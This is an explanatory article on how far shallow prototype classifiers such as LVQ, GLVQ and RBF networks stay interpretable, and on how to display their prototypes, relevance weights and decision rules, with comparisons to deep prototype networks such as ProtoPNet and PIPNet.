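# How far visualising learned prototypes keeps a shallow prototype network interpretable as it grows

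## What a shallow prototype network is and what makes it readable

A prototype network classifies an input by comparing it with a set of reference examples, called prototypes, which it learns during training. Each prototype has a class label, and the input receives the label of the prototype it most resembles. The network is *shallow* if it compares the prototypes with the input itself, without first transforming the input through a deep neural network. Prototypes in a shallow network therefore have the same form as the inputs. If the inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, the prototypes are too, and a person can look at them.

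This is why shallow prototype networks are regarded as interpretable. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) use the definition from a textbook by Christoph Molnar, that a model is interpretable if people can understand its behaviour and predictions. A common alternative is to explain an opaque model's predictions afterwards with a second method, such as LIME or SHAP. Such methods only approximate the model's outputs and may misrepresent its logic. A prototype network needs no approximation, because the comparison a person reads is the one the network computed.

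### Classifying by the nearest prototype

The oldest member of the family is learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s. *LVQ_PAK The Learning Vector Quantization Program Package*, the manual Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992) wrote for their own software, describes the method. LVQ places vectors in the input space, usually several for each class, and gives any new input the class of the nearest vector. The manual calls these prototypes "codebook vectors", and other authors call them "reference vectors". Under this winner-takes-all rule, the nearest prototype alone decides the class, however close the others are.

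"Nearest" normally refers to Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry. For an input $x$ and a prototype $w$ with $n$ features each, the squared distance is

$$d^2(x,w)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-w_j)^2 .$$

Squaring does not change which distance is smallest, so one can skip the square root when looking for the winner.

Take a problem with two features, two prototypes for class A, one for class B, and the input (2, 2):

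| Prototype | Position | From first feature | From second feature | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A2 | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B1 | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A1 is nearest, so the input goes to class A. A2 and B1 tie at 5, which has no consequence at all.

The same three positions determine the class of every other point in the plane, because the border between two prototypes runs halfway between them. A reader can therefore work out the whole classifier by hand. Here a point belongs to class B if its first feature is larger than 2.5 and also larger than its second feature, and otherwise it belongs to class A. Moving the input from (2, 2) to (2.6, 2) changes its class from A to B, because its squared distance is now 3.56 to A1 and 2.96 to B1.

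Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, call LVQ particularly intuitive because each class has one or more representatives, each with a region around it. They contrast these prototypes, which are typical examples, with the examples a support vector machine keeps, which are the extreme ones closest to the border between classes.

### How training moves the prototypes

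Whether the prototypes end up typical depends on how training moves them. In LVQ1, the basic version, training goes through labelled examples one at a time and moves only the winning prototype. The winner moves a small fraction of the way towards the example if it has the right class, and away by the same fraction if it has the wrong one. Kohonen and colleagues recommend starting with a fraction below 0.1. With a fraction of 0.05, an example of class A at (2, 2) moves A1 from (1, 1) to (1.05, 1.05). An example of class B at the same point would instead move A1 to (0.95, 0.95).

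A later variant, LVQ2.1, adjusts two prototypes at once when an example falls near the border between them. It pulls the right-class prototype closer and pushes the wrong-class prototype away. Both move by the same fraction of their distance from the example, so the farther prototype moves more. Once the prototypes are in sensible starting positions, the farther one is usually the wrong-class prototype, so the pushes outweigh the pulls and the prototypes drift apart. Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, traced this drift to the update rule and reproduced it in a small experiment with one prototype per class, where the distance between the two kept growing during training.

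Their replacement, generalized LVQ or GLVQ, starts from a quantity to minimise. For each training example, let $d^+$ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype of its own class and $d^-$ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Then

$$\mu=\frac{d^+-d^-}{d^++d^-}$$

lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative exactly when the network classifies the example correctly. For an example of class A at (2, 2) it is (2 − 5)/(2 + 5), or about −0.43. Training adds up an increasing function of $\mu$ over all examples and takes small downhill steps on the total. Sato and Yamada chose a function that gives most weight to examples near the border, since those are the ones that can still change sides.

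Each step pulls the nearest prototype of the correct class with a weight proportional to $d^-$ and pushes the nearest prototype of a wrong class with a weight proportional to $d^+$. In the example, the weights are in the ratio 5 to 2, and A1 moves about 1.6 times as far as B1. With equal weights, as in LVQ2.1, B1 would instead move about 1.6 times as far as A1. In a test on printed Chinese characters, with 500 classes and one prototype per class, GLVQ misclassified 0.05 per cent of the characters, compared with 0.11 per cent for LVQ2.1 and 0.23 per cent for a method that used the average of each class as its template.

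The drift matters for readability as well as accuracy. Without A2, the example has only two prototypes, A1 and B1, and the border between them runs at 2.5 on the first feature. Moving A1 to (−9, 1) and B1 to (14, 1) would leave that border in place, so the classifier would sort every input as before, but neither prototype would resemble anything in the data. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes are worth looking at, and a builder has to check them separately.

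### Three conditions for reading the model

Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons for calling shallow prototype networks interpretable. Each is a condition that a network can fail to meet while meeting the other two.

The prototypes must lie in the input space or be easy for a person to map back to it. They then provide an exemplar for each class and a summary of what sets the classes apart, and a domain expert can inspect both before the model classifies anything. In their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Saralajew and colleagues clipped the pixel values of ordinary prototypes to the permitted range after every training step, so that each one remained a valid image.

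The input space of a prototype network is often a space of computed features rather than raw data, which makes the prototypes harder to read. Kohonen and colleagues warn that few of the traditional neural-network methods were built for raw pixels or raw sound, and that most users first convert the data into features. In the GLVQ test, each Chinese character entered the classifier as 256 orientation features, so the 500 prototypes were lists of 256 numbers, and nobody could have recognised a character in them without a further step. The network was still shallow, but reading it required knowing what the features meant. Prototypes are even harder to read in the kernel versions of LVQ that Nova and Estévez review. These compare data in a space of much higher dimension, where each prototype exists only as a set of coefficients over the training examples, so the reader gets a class label and a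 distance but no prototype to look at.

The distance, too, must follow an equation that people can understand, because the reader wants to know in what respect an input differs from a prototype. In the table above, B1 is 5 units away from the input, and 4 of those units come from the first feature. If the equation is opaque, the reader learns that the model treats two things as alike but can't find out why.

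Some distance measures are easier to read than others. Some versions of LVQ learn one weight per feature, which a person can read as a list of what matters. Others learn a full matrix of weights to allow for features that vary together, and for images of 28 by 28 pixels that matrix has 614,656 entries. Even the plain distance is a sum of 784 terms on such an image. People compare the two images by eye instead of going through those terms, and their judgement may not match the computed distance. A digit shifted by a few pixels looks the same to a person but can be far away in pixel distance.

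Finally, the reader must be able to follow the rule that turns distances into a class. Under winner-takes-all, an input is classed as A because A1 is the nearest prototype, and not as B because B1 is farther away. A weighted rule, such as the one in a radial basis function network, adds up similarities to all the stored centres, so a less similar centre with a large weight can affect the result more than the nearest one. When that happens, the best match doesn't explain the classification.

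Meeting all three conditions has drawbacks, including lower accuracy, which Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge. On MNIST, GLVQ with two prototypes per digit classified 80.5 per cent of the test images correctly. That is poor for MNIST, but expected from a method that compares pixels directly and has only 20 prototypes. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn against assuming that interpretable models must be less accurate. They have a good case for tables of meaningful variables, where most methods perform about equally well, but they grant that neural networks currently have the advantage on raw data such as images.

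The other drawback is size, because each prototype is as large as an input and each class needs its own. Saralajew and colleagues calculate that an LVQ model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would have 150 million parameters with just one prototype per class. ResNet50, a well-known deep network for the same task, has 26 million.

One remedy is to stop tying prototypes to single classes. Saralajew and colleagues call a prototype without a fixed class a *component*. Its presence or absence can count as evidence for a class, and several classes can share it, so the model may need fewer components. Their method, classification-by-components, reduces to GLVQ when each class relies entirely on the presence of one component. They hold that sharing does not harm interpretability. That seems plausible for the first two conditions, since one can still display a component and measure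 a distance to it, but the third is harder to meet because the reader has to know what each component means for each class.

### Why deep prototype networks are at best partly interpretable

Much recent research addresses the accuracy problem differently, by putting a deep neural network before the comparison. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) credits the idea to the 2019 image classifier ProtoPNet and a predecessor, while Saralajew and colleagues find it earlier, in LeNet5, a digit recogniser from 1998. In these models, the deep network first converts the image into learned features, known as the latent space. The prototypes are points in that space. The model measures similarity there, and a final layer turns the similarities into a class. This improves accuracy a great deal. Deep models of this kind, including one built by Saralajew and colleagues, correctly classify between 84 and 88 per cent of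 the images in CUB, a demanding benchmark of bird photographs.

The first condition now holds only indirectly, because a latent prototype is not an image and designers must show training images, or patches of them, that resemble it. The second condition fails because a deep network determines which images are close together, and nobody can say why it places them that way. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that calling these models interpretable is misleading. At best they are partially interpretable, because a person can follow the last step, from similarities to class, if the final layer is well designed.

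They apply the same verdict to their own deep model. When they looked through its bird classifications, they could not explain why one component mattered more than another. Where an image patch covered both bird and background, they were often unsure which of the two the network had used. In one case, the absence of water in the background counted as evidence that the bird was a cardinal. That is a reasonable pattern to find in the photographs, but a birdwatcher would hardly expect it to be a feature of cardinals.

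Rudin and colleagues are more favourable to deep networks. They too distinguish fully from partially interpretable models, and they generally prefer fully interpretable ones for tabular data. For natural images, however, they recommend neural networks that reason from past cases because, they argue, these show people what happens at intermediate steps without losing accuracy. The disagreement is over whether seeing which patches the model matched helps when the reason for the match stays hidden. It probably helps with some mistakes, such as a match on a patch that contains only background, but when a patch contains both bird and background, it cannot show which of them caused the match.

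*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) examines how much of the latent comparison an explanation must state to guarantee the prediction. It found that this takes a large number of components, and that the explanations people commonly draw from such networks may be misleading. A deep prototype network may therefore give its user a lot to read as well as a similarity that no one can explain.

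### The two caveats

A shallow network avoids the problem of the hidden similarity, and Saralajew and colleagues call theirs inherently interpretable. They qualify this in an appendix, where they say that interpreting a shallow model relies on a visualisation that suits the end user. They add that a model that becomes too large can be complicated to interpret, as can a decision tree, which classifies by a branching series of questions.

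Neither remark is an experimental finding. The shallow models on MNIST all use a fixed number of 20 prototypes or components, so the experiments don't compare models of different sizes. The researchers judged what the components mean by inspecting them, and the paper reports no study with other readers. Saralajew and colleagues say that the field still lacks quantitative ways to assess interpretations. They stress this most for deep models, where they fear that users will largely see what they expect to see.

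Computing limits help explain why nobody settled the question of size earlier. When Kohonen and colleagues discussed how many prototypes a model could have, they named recognition time and computing power as the upper limit. Their example with 200 prototypes took about 110 seconds to run on a personal computer of the day. Faster computers allow far more prototypes, but they don't make the result easier for a person to read.

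The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard that person's task is. Rudin and colleagues point out that sparsity, meaning that a model has few parts, is often one component of interpretability and should not be treated as equivalent to it. For images it is usually the wrong measure, since a classifier that used only a handful of pixels would make little sense to anyone. The LVQ model for ImageNet has 150 million parameters, which a person could not make sense of as a list of numbers. Displayed as images, they become a thousand pictures, one for each class, and a person could take in any one of them at a glance. Good display thus removes most of the difficulty of reading a single prototype, but it is an open question how many prototypes a person can go through and still know what the model will do with the next input.

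## How to display the learned prototypes

A learned prototype is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the input. The list has to be displayed in a form people can understand, and the best form depends on the data. Saralajew and colleagues tested their models on images, the easiest case, and left other kinds of data, such as time series, to future work.

### Images

To display an image prototype, one arranges its numbers back into rows and columns and gives each a shade of grey. But training can produce values that no pixel can have. Suppose a pixel is 0.1 in a prototype and 0.9 in a training example of another class, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. An update that pushes the prototype away from the example by a fifth of the difference moves the pixel to −0.06, which is below the scale's minimum.

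Plotting software usually handles out-of-range pixel values in one of two ways, and both can mislead. It may draw everything below 0 as black, which hides part of what goes into the distance. Or it may stretch the scale to fit, so that a single pixel at −3 compresses all the valid pixels into the lightest quarter of the range and the digit nearly vanishes. Clipping the prototypes themselves after every training step, as Saralajew and colleagues did on MNIST, avoids both problems in a way that clipping only the displayed copy does not, because the displayed image is then exactly what the network compares with the input.

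The decision rule has some effect on whether a valid image is recognisable. Saralajew and colleagues compared the components of an ordinary radial basis function (RBF) network, whose weights can take any value, with those of a version whose weights for each class had to be positive and add up to 1. They found the second set easier to interpret. This is probably because unrestricted weights let the network subtract one component from another, so no single component has to look like something recognisable. The restricted network was also much less accurate on MNIST, at 77.3 per cent compared with 92.2 per cent for the ordinary one.

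### Tables

A row of a table has no natural picture. One option is to draw a profile, with the features along the horizontal axis and each prototype's values shown as a line or a set of bars.

A urine test for adrenal tumours shows what such a display has to convey. Doctors often find these tumours on a scan for something else, and must then tell the few carcinomas from the many harmless growths. Carcinomas tend to make steroid hormones incompletely, so their precursors build up. In *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*, Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) evaluated the test on new patients in a study called EURINE-ACT. Saralajew and colleagues cite this study as an application of interpretable prototype networks.

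According to *Review of Diagnostic Modalities for Adrenal Incidentaloma*, the test gave a high-risk profile for 84.7 per cent of the 98 patients with carcinoma and 8.2 per cent of the 1,919 without it. This amounts to about 83 correct warnings and 157 false ones, so a doctor who receives a high-risk result has good reason to ask which steroids produced it.

An earlier study, from 2011, gives an idea of how long a steroid profile can be. It covered 32 steroid breakdown products in 45 patients with carcinoma and 102 with benign tumours. *Future Directions in Diagnosis, Prognosis and Disease Monitoring of Adrenocortical Carcinoma* lists nine of the 32 as raised in carcinoma and three as the most informative. One of the three, known as THS, was the best single marker according to *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?*

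A prototype for such data is a list of 32 values, which make a jagged line that is hard to remember when plotted in arbitrary order. *Adrenal Incidentaloma* has a figure that arranges the values better, plotting those of the 2011 patients in four groups by class of steroid, with a box for the spread of each steroid in each type of tumour. The prototypes could be drawn over similar boxes, so that readers would see at once if one lay outside the range of real patients.

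A profile does not show how much each feature counts. For the versions of LVQ that learn a weight $\lambda_j$ for each feature, Nova and Estévez give the squared distance as

$$d_\lambda^2(x,w)=\sum_{j}\lambda_j\,(x_j-w_j)^2 .$$

These weights belong in the display, but they don't replace the profile. Here is an invented example with three measurements and one prototype for each type of tumour:

| Measurement | Carcinoma prototype | Benign prototype | Gap | Relevance weight | Weight × gap |
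|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Measurement 1 has the most influence. When a patient's value on a measurement rises by one unit, the difference between the two squared distances changes by twice the weight times the gap between the prototypes, which is 1.4 for measurement 1, 0.3 for measurement 2 and 0.6 for measurement 3. This product is worth plotting under the profile, because someone who saw only the profile would pick measurement 2 as the most important, since the prototypes are farthest apart there, and someone who saw only the weights would pick measurement 3.

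The weights also depend on the units. Switching a measurement from milligrams to micrograms multiplies its values by a thousand, so its weight must shrink by a factor of a million to leave the distance unchanged. Builders should put all features on a common scale before training. Otherwise, a tiny weight may mean only that the feature's values were large.

Versions of LVQ with a full relevance matrix add a number for every pair of features. With 32 features there are 496 pairs, and plotting only the 32 single weights can mislead a reader about which inputs are close to a prototype. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1, and the matrix entry for the pair, which counts twice in the squared distance, is −0.9. An input one unit above the prototype on both features has a squared distance of 0.2, while an input one unit above on the first and one unit below on the second has a squared distance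 of 3.8. A reader who knew only the single weights would calculate 2 for both.

### Text and sequences

Free prototypes work badly for text. A common way to turn a text into numbers is to count its words. If one text is "the room was cold" and another is "the soup was cold", their average contains one "the", one "was", one "cold", half a "room" and half a "soup". A reader can still guess the original texts from this average, but an average of hundreds of texts is a long list of small fractions that loses the word order and puts the most common words at the top.

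Bien and Tibshirani (2011) make the same point in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification* about data in which each item is an English word, since a mixture of hundreds of words tells a reader very little. Listing the words with the largest values may convey a topic, but it loses everything that depends on word order, such as what a "not" applies to.

Some data, such as strings of symbols, may come only with a measure of how much any two items differ, rather than as lists of numbers. Nova and Estévez describe versions of LVQ for such data. As in the kernel versions, the prototypes exist only as coefficients over the training examples. One can display the examples with the largest coefficients, which works if a few of them make up most of the prototype.

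Using real examples as prototypes is simpler. Bien and Tibshirani did this with 1,708 proteins, which they compared by the short stretches of amino acids they shared. Each prototype was then an actual protein whose sequence a biologist could look up.

### Free prototypes or real examples

Bien and Tibshirani's method draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate example and looks for a small set of balls that contain as many examples of the right class, and as few of other classes, as possible. It adds one prototype at a time, always choosing the one whose ball best balances these two aims. On 7,291 handwritten digits from American postcodes, the first choice was a 1 whose ball contained 986 images of ones and four images of other digits. Bien and Tibshirani print both numbers above the picture. Any display of prototypes could do the same, so that readers can see how much of the class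 each prototype represents.

They also compared about 100 selected images with 100 averages, ten for each digit, from K-means, which sorts the examples of a class into groups and averages each group. The selected images were sharper and more varied. Averaging blurs whatever differs within a group, so an average of sevens with and without a crossbar has a faint crossbar that is in none of the original images.

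As Bien and Tibshirani concede, free prototypes can be more accurate, especially when there are many features and no real example lies near the best position. When they compared methods by Euclidean distance, LVQ and K-means could place prototypes anywhere, so they let their own method choose from the 100 averages as well as the real images.

They used only real images as prototypes with the tangent distance, which allows for small variations in how people write a digit. A set of 3,372 prototypes misclassified 2.49 per cent of the test images, compared with 3.09 per cent when they kept all 7,291 training images. They point out that the 2.49 per cent is somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of several results on the test images. A set of 3,372 images is also too large for a person to look through, so the result doesn't show that a short list of real examples can match a short list of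 free prototypes.

Real examples may not be typical of their class. Bien and Tibshirani note that older methods for thinning out a data set tend to keep the examples on the border between classes. Keeping these makes sense for fast classification, but it shows the reader mostly odd cases. A real example also has accidental details, such as a wobble in the pen stroke, which a reader may mistake for a feature of the class. In a medical test, a real example is one patient's record, which the builder may not be free to show.

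For text and sequences, real examples are clearly better. For images and tables, a builder can train free prototypes, replace each with the nearest training example of its class, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy hardly drops, the real examples are probably the better choice. If it drops a lot, the builder should keep the free prototypes and show the nearest real examples beside them, labelled as neighbours. If the display showed only the real examples while the network still used the free prototypes, people would no longer see what the network compares inputs with.

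### Planes of variations

A prototype doesn't have to be a single point. Saralajew and colleagues also trained components that are planes of variations. Each has a base image $w$ and a set of directions in which the image can change without adding to the distance. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the plane contains every image $w+W\theta$, where $\theta$ lists how far to go in each direction. The tangent distance runs from the input $x$ to the nearest point of the plane, which is

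$$w^*(x)=w+WW^{\mathsf T}(x-w).$$

This raises accuracy considerably but leaves more to display. In the MNIST models, each component consists of a base image and 12 directions, or 13 images in all. The base image can be displayed like any other prototype. A direction has positive and negative values, and as a plain grey picture it means little to most people. A short strip is easier to read, with the base image in the middle and the results of subtracting and adding some of the direction on either side. The strip should extend about as far along the direction as the training examples do.

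Readers should be careful about naming the learned directions. In the earlier form of the tangent distance that Bien and Tibshirani used, people could name the variations, such as the thickness and slant of a digit. Learned directions are less definite, because one can rotate the whole set within the plane without changing any distance. Training therefore does not favour putting slant in one direction and thickness in another. When Saralajew and colleagues suggest using such planes in a deep network, they call each direction a "basis concept", which seems an overstatement. A builder can at least rotate the directions after training so that the first follows the largest variation among the examples, the second the next largest, and so on.

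The plane also extends without limit. Take a base point at (1, 1) and a single direction along the first feature. An input at (9, 1) is 8 units from the base, but its tangent distance is 0, so it counts as a perfect match. Saralajew and colleagues describe a version that limits how far one can move from the base, and with a limit of 2 the distance would be 6. They did not clip their planes to valid images, although they did clip ordinary prototypes. For any single decision, it is therefore best to show the nearest point on the plane, $w^*(x)$, beside the input, since that is the image the network used. If it no longer looks like a digit, the plane has matched the input at a point too far from the base.

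### Small patches

A component can also be smaller than the input. In another MNIST experiment, Saralajew and colleagues used patches of 7 by 7 pixels, a sixteenth of the image, each with four directions of variation. The network slides every patch across the image and keeps only the best match, wherever it occurs.

A picture of a patch on its own is not enough. One of the patches was an upper right corner, which helps to identify a seven, but a corner of that size could come from many shapes. Saralajew and colleagues drew boxes on sample images to show where each patch had matched. When they plotted several correctly classified sevens, they could clearly see that the network had learned two ways of writing the digit, the American one and the European one with a crossbar.

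### Tracing deep prototypes back to images

A latent prototype has no image of its own, so at the end of training ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the latent representation of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. The displayed patch then corresponds to the prototype the network uses, much as a selected example does in a shallow network. Some later networks skip this replacement. One of them, PIPNet, displays the ten training patches that best match each prototype.

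Locating a prototype in the image is also difficult. The latent representation is a coarse grid, so the software enlarges a map of the similarities to the size of the image and draws a box around the strongest area. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) point out that the box tends to include far more than the relevant pixels. They also tried a finer method, which traces relevance back through the layers of the network. For one prototype of the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, the box was on the back of the head, while the finer method highlighted the beak. A reader cannot tell which of the two locations is right.

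Even an exact location would not explain why the network treats two patches as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches close together in the latent space also look alike to people, and vice versa. They trained three ProtoPNets on the CUB bird photographs, each built on a different deep network.

For the first test, they took a photograph in which the network had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head. They then computed noise, invisible to people, that would move the match elsewhere without changing any colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. After they added the noise, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. It still classified the bird correctly, so only the explanation was wrong.

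This noise was deliberate, and a user may never meet anything like it. In a second, more realistic test, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when pictures come from different sources. People can hardly see the difference. But when the trained networks received a test photograph of one of these species without this compression, the similarity to the best-matching prototype fell sharply. The networks had been using traces of the compression to recognise the species, and the displayed patches didn't show this. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that such displays are useful, but they urge caution. They worry most about medical images, where people are less likely than with birds to notice an absurd match.

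A shallow network is much less open to the first problem. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, noise of the same strength in every pixel changes the Euclidean distance to any prototype by at most 0.88, which is less than the effect of turning one pixel from black to white. A change that small can't turn a distant prototype into a near-perfect match, but it can still change a close decision. When Saralajew and colleagues attacked GLVQ with changes of up to 1 in Euclidean distance, its accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points, to 59.6 per cent. The second problem can affect any classifier, including a shallow network, which will use a trace that separates the classes if it is large enough to affect the distance.

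### Showing several patches for each prototype

A single patch is ambiguous even when it is in the right place, because the reader can't tell whether the network responded to its colour, shape, texture or contrast. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by showing several patches for each prototype, so that the reader can look for what they have in common.

ProtoConcepts represents each prototype as a ball in the latent space instead of a point. All points inside the ball count as equally similar to the prototype, so any training patch that falls inside illustrates it equally well. This is more faithful than showing a few near neighbours of a point, because the network would give those neighbours different similarity scores.

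One example in the ProtoConcepts paper is the male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet's single patch showed a red throat, so a reader would naturally conclude that the prototype stood for red throats. The patches from ProtoConcepts included both red and grey throats, and the prototype seemed to stand more broadly for a grey head and the transition to a white breast.

The additional patches have little effect on accuracy. On CUB, Ma and colleagues added their method to three existing networks, and accuracy stayed within about 1.2 percentage points of the originals, sometimes above and sometimes below. The balls can be too small or too large, though. In one network with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 with any training patches inside their balls, and accuracy fell to 81.5 per cent after the researchers removed the rest. A radius of 4.5 kept 188 prototypes and 85.2 per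 cent accuracy. At 5.0 all 202 prototypes had patches, but as balls grow they take in patches with less in common, and the display becomes ambiguous again.

Ma and colleagues also tested the displays on crowd workers, who saw the explanations for a bird's two most likely classes and had to choose the one the network had predicted. The workers were right 51.5 per cent of the time with single patches, hardly better than guessing, and 62.1 per cent of the time with several patches. The improvement is real but modest, and the test used only ten photographs.

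In a shallow network, the prototype already has a definite picture. Additional examples are useful because they show the range of inputs the prototype wins, which the picture alone can't. A free prototype of a seven with a faint crossbar is much easier to understand next to five sevens with crossbars and five without.

### Checking the display for failures

Some failures are visible only when one looks at all of a model's prototypes together. Saralajew and colleagues set out to improve classification-by-components, and found that the original version, trained on MNIST, had learned several identical components for the digit zero and none specific to four, five, eight or nine. Its choice among those four digits was therefore close to a guess. Their own version still learned some duplicates, but fewer. They also report that a component sometimes stops learning before it reaches a useful position.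 Since their components start as random pixels, one that stops early enough will look like noise.

Deep networks have similar faults. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten prototypes ProtoPNet had learned for the western grebe, a water bird, showed the neck. Two of the ten for the red-breasted merganser showed only background. In a network for everyday objects, a prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles in the test images.

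The checklist below covers failures in both shallow and deep networks, with a way to confirm each one.

| Failure | How it shows | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Values outside the valid range | A washed-out picture, or large areas of solid black or white | Print the smallest and largest value of each prototype |
| A component that stopped learning | A picture of noise | Compare it with its starting values |
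| Repeated prototypes | The same picture several times, while some classes have none | Measure the distances between prototypes |
| A prototype that has drifted away from the data | A picture unlike any real input, although accuracy is good | Find the nearest training example and see how far away it is |
| An average of different types | Faint or doubled strokes, or a profile that fits no real case | Show a sample of the inputs the prototype wins |
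| A profile with unequal units or no weights | One feature towers over the rest | Put features on a common scale and plot weight × gap |
| A plane that stretches too far | A very small distance to an input unlike the base image | Display the nearest point of the plane |
| A patch without its surroundings | Readers disagree about what it is | Box the patch in several whole images |
| An imprecise box in a deep network | The box moves between eye, beak and neck from one image to the next | Trace the patch back by a second method |
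| A background prototype | A patch with no part of the object in it | Replace the background and see if the similarity changes |
| A cue that people can't see | Nothing looks wrong | Save the image in another format and compare the similarities |

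## How to display the rule that turns similarity into a decision

In a winner-takes-all model, good pictures of the prototypes explain almost everything, because the nearest prototype alone decides the class. When a model adds up evidence from many prototypes, the reader also needs the numbers that determine how much each one counts. Without them, the reader can recognise every prototype and still not know why an input received its class.

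*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* has an invented example with two species of penguin and five prototypes. The model multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in image 1 | Similarity in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
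| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

A display that shows only the best-matching prototype can give the same explanation for different decisions. In one example, image 1 scores 47 points for emperor penguin and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as royal. Image 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as emperor. In both images the best match is the royal beak, with a similarity of 8. The network in this example is deep, but the problem arises in the last step, which turns similarities into a decision, and a shallow network can have it too.

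### Radial basis function networks

An RBF network turns the distance from an input $x$ to each of its components $w_k$ into a similarity,

$$s_k(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2(x,w_k)}{\sigma_k}\right),$$

which is 1 if the input equals the component and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The number $\sigma_k$, known as the temperature, controls how quickly it falls. Each class $c$ then gets the score

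$$z_c(x)=\sum_k a_{c,k}\,s_k(x),$$

and the class with the highest score wins. The weights $a_{c,k}$ can be positive or negative and of any size.

Suppose class A relies on one component with a weight of 1, and class B relies on another with a weight of 4. An input has a similarity of 0.8 to A's component and 0.3 to B's. Class A scores 0.8 and class B scores 1.2, so the network assigns the input to B. Someone who saw only the pictures of the components and the similarities would have predicted A.

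Saralajew and colleagues think this problem explains why researchers have not used RBF networks as interpretable models. The scores are also unbounded, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 1.2 is high or low without seeing the other classes' scores.

The temperatures can also mislead a reader. If each component has its own temperature, the nearest component may not be the most similar. For example, a component at a squared distance of 40 with a temperature of 40 has a similarity of 0.37, while one at a squared distance of 50 with a temperature of 100 has a similarity of 0.61. A builder can avoid this by giving all components the same temperature. When Saralajew and colleagues did so on MNIST, the RBF network's accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. If the temperatures differ, the display should print similarities, not distances, under the pictures.

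### Free weights in PIPNet

Forbidding negative weights does not solve the problem, as PIPNet shows. This deep prototype network compares every patch of a photograph with all its prototypes, keeps the best match for each prototype, and adds up the matches using weights that cannot be negative. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares the method to a scoring sheet on which prototypes can add points for a class but never subtract them.

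PIPNet's rule is easier to display than most. Training pushes most of its weights to zero, and as *Beyond $L_2$* notes, the predicted class's score can be computed exactly from the few prototypes with a non-zero weight for that class. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, every prototype has a small influence on every class, so a short list of prototypes always omits part of the score. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), PIPNet's explanations show the image regions that match prototypes whose weight exceeds a threshold.

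However, the weights can still be any size. In a PIPNet trained on the CUB bird photographs, Saralajew and colleagues found an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. At these average weights, a match of 0.5 adds about 7 points for the blue jay, but a match must reach 0.81 to add as much for the green jay.

They also found photographs that PIPNet had misclassified for this reason. In a photograph of a fish crow, the most similar component was a feather pattern that correctly indicated a crow, but a hooked beak, which matched less well, had a larger weight and made the network choose the common raven. In another case, the scarlet tanager and the summer tanager shared a component for head colour. It had a larger weight for the scarlet tanager, which made the network wrongly choose that species.

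Printing the similarity, the weight and their product beside each patch would make such errors easy to spot. It would not help readers much in predicting the next decision, because they would have to remember a different scale for every class. A builder can put all classes on one scale by requiring the weights of each class to be positive and add up to 1. The score is then a weighted average of similarities, and a weight of 0.3 means the component accounts for 30 per cent of the evidence for any class. In the example with classes A and B, both weights become 1, and A wins by 0.8 to 0.3.

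Saralajew and colleagues consider the problem solved once the weights meet this condition. The condition does solve the problem of scale, but the most similar component may still not determine the winning class. Suppose class A has a weight of 0.2 on a component with a similarity of 0.8, and a weight of 0.8 on one with a similarity of 0.1. Its score is 0.24, which is lower than the 0.3 scored by a class that relies entirely on a component with a similarity of 0.3. The reader still needs to see the weights, although they are now much easier to understand.

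Positive weights with a fixed total also create a new difficulty, because a class can tie with another that has all the same features and one more. To put numbers on a thought experiment from the same paper, suppose classes A and B share four features and A has a fifth that B lacks. An image of A contains all five. Each class's score is a weighted average of the matches to its own features, and these are all perfect, so A and B both score 1 whatever the weights are.

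Letting the weights differ can break the tie. With a weight of 0.9 on each of A's five features and 1 on each of B's four, an image of A scores 4.5 for A and 4 for B, while an image of B scores 3.6 for A and 4 for B. So some of PIPNet's unequal weights may be necessary for telling similar birds apart, and making them equal could reduce accuracy a lot. The alternative is to let class B count the absence of A's fifth feature as evidence.

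### Classification-by-components

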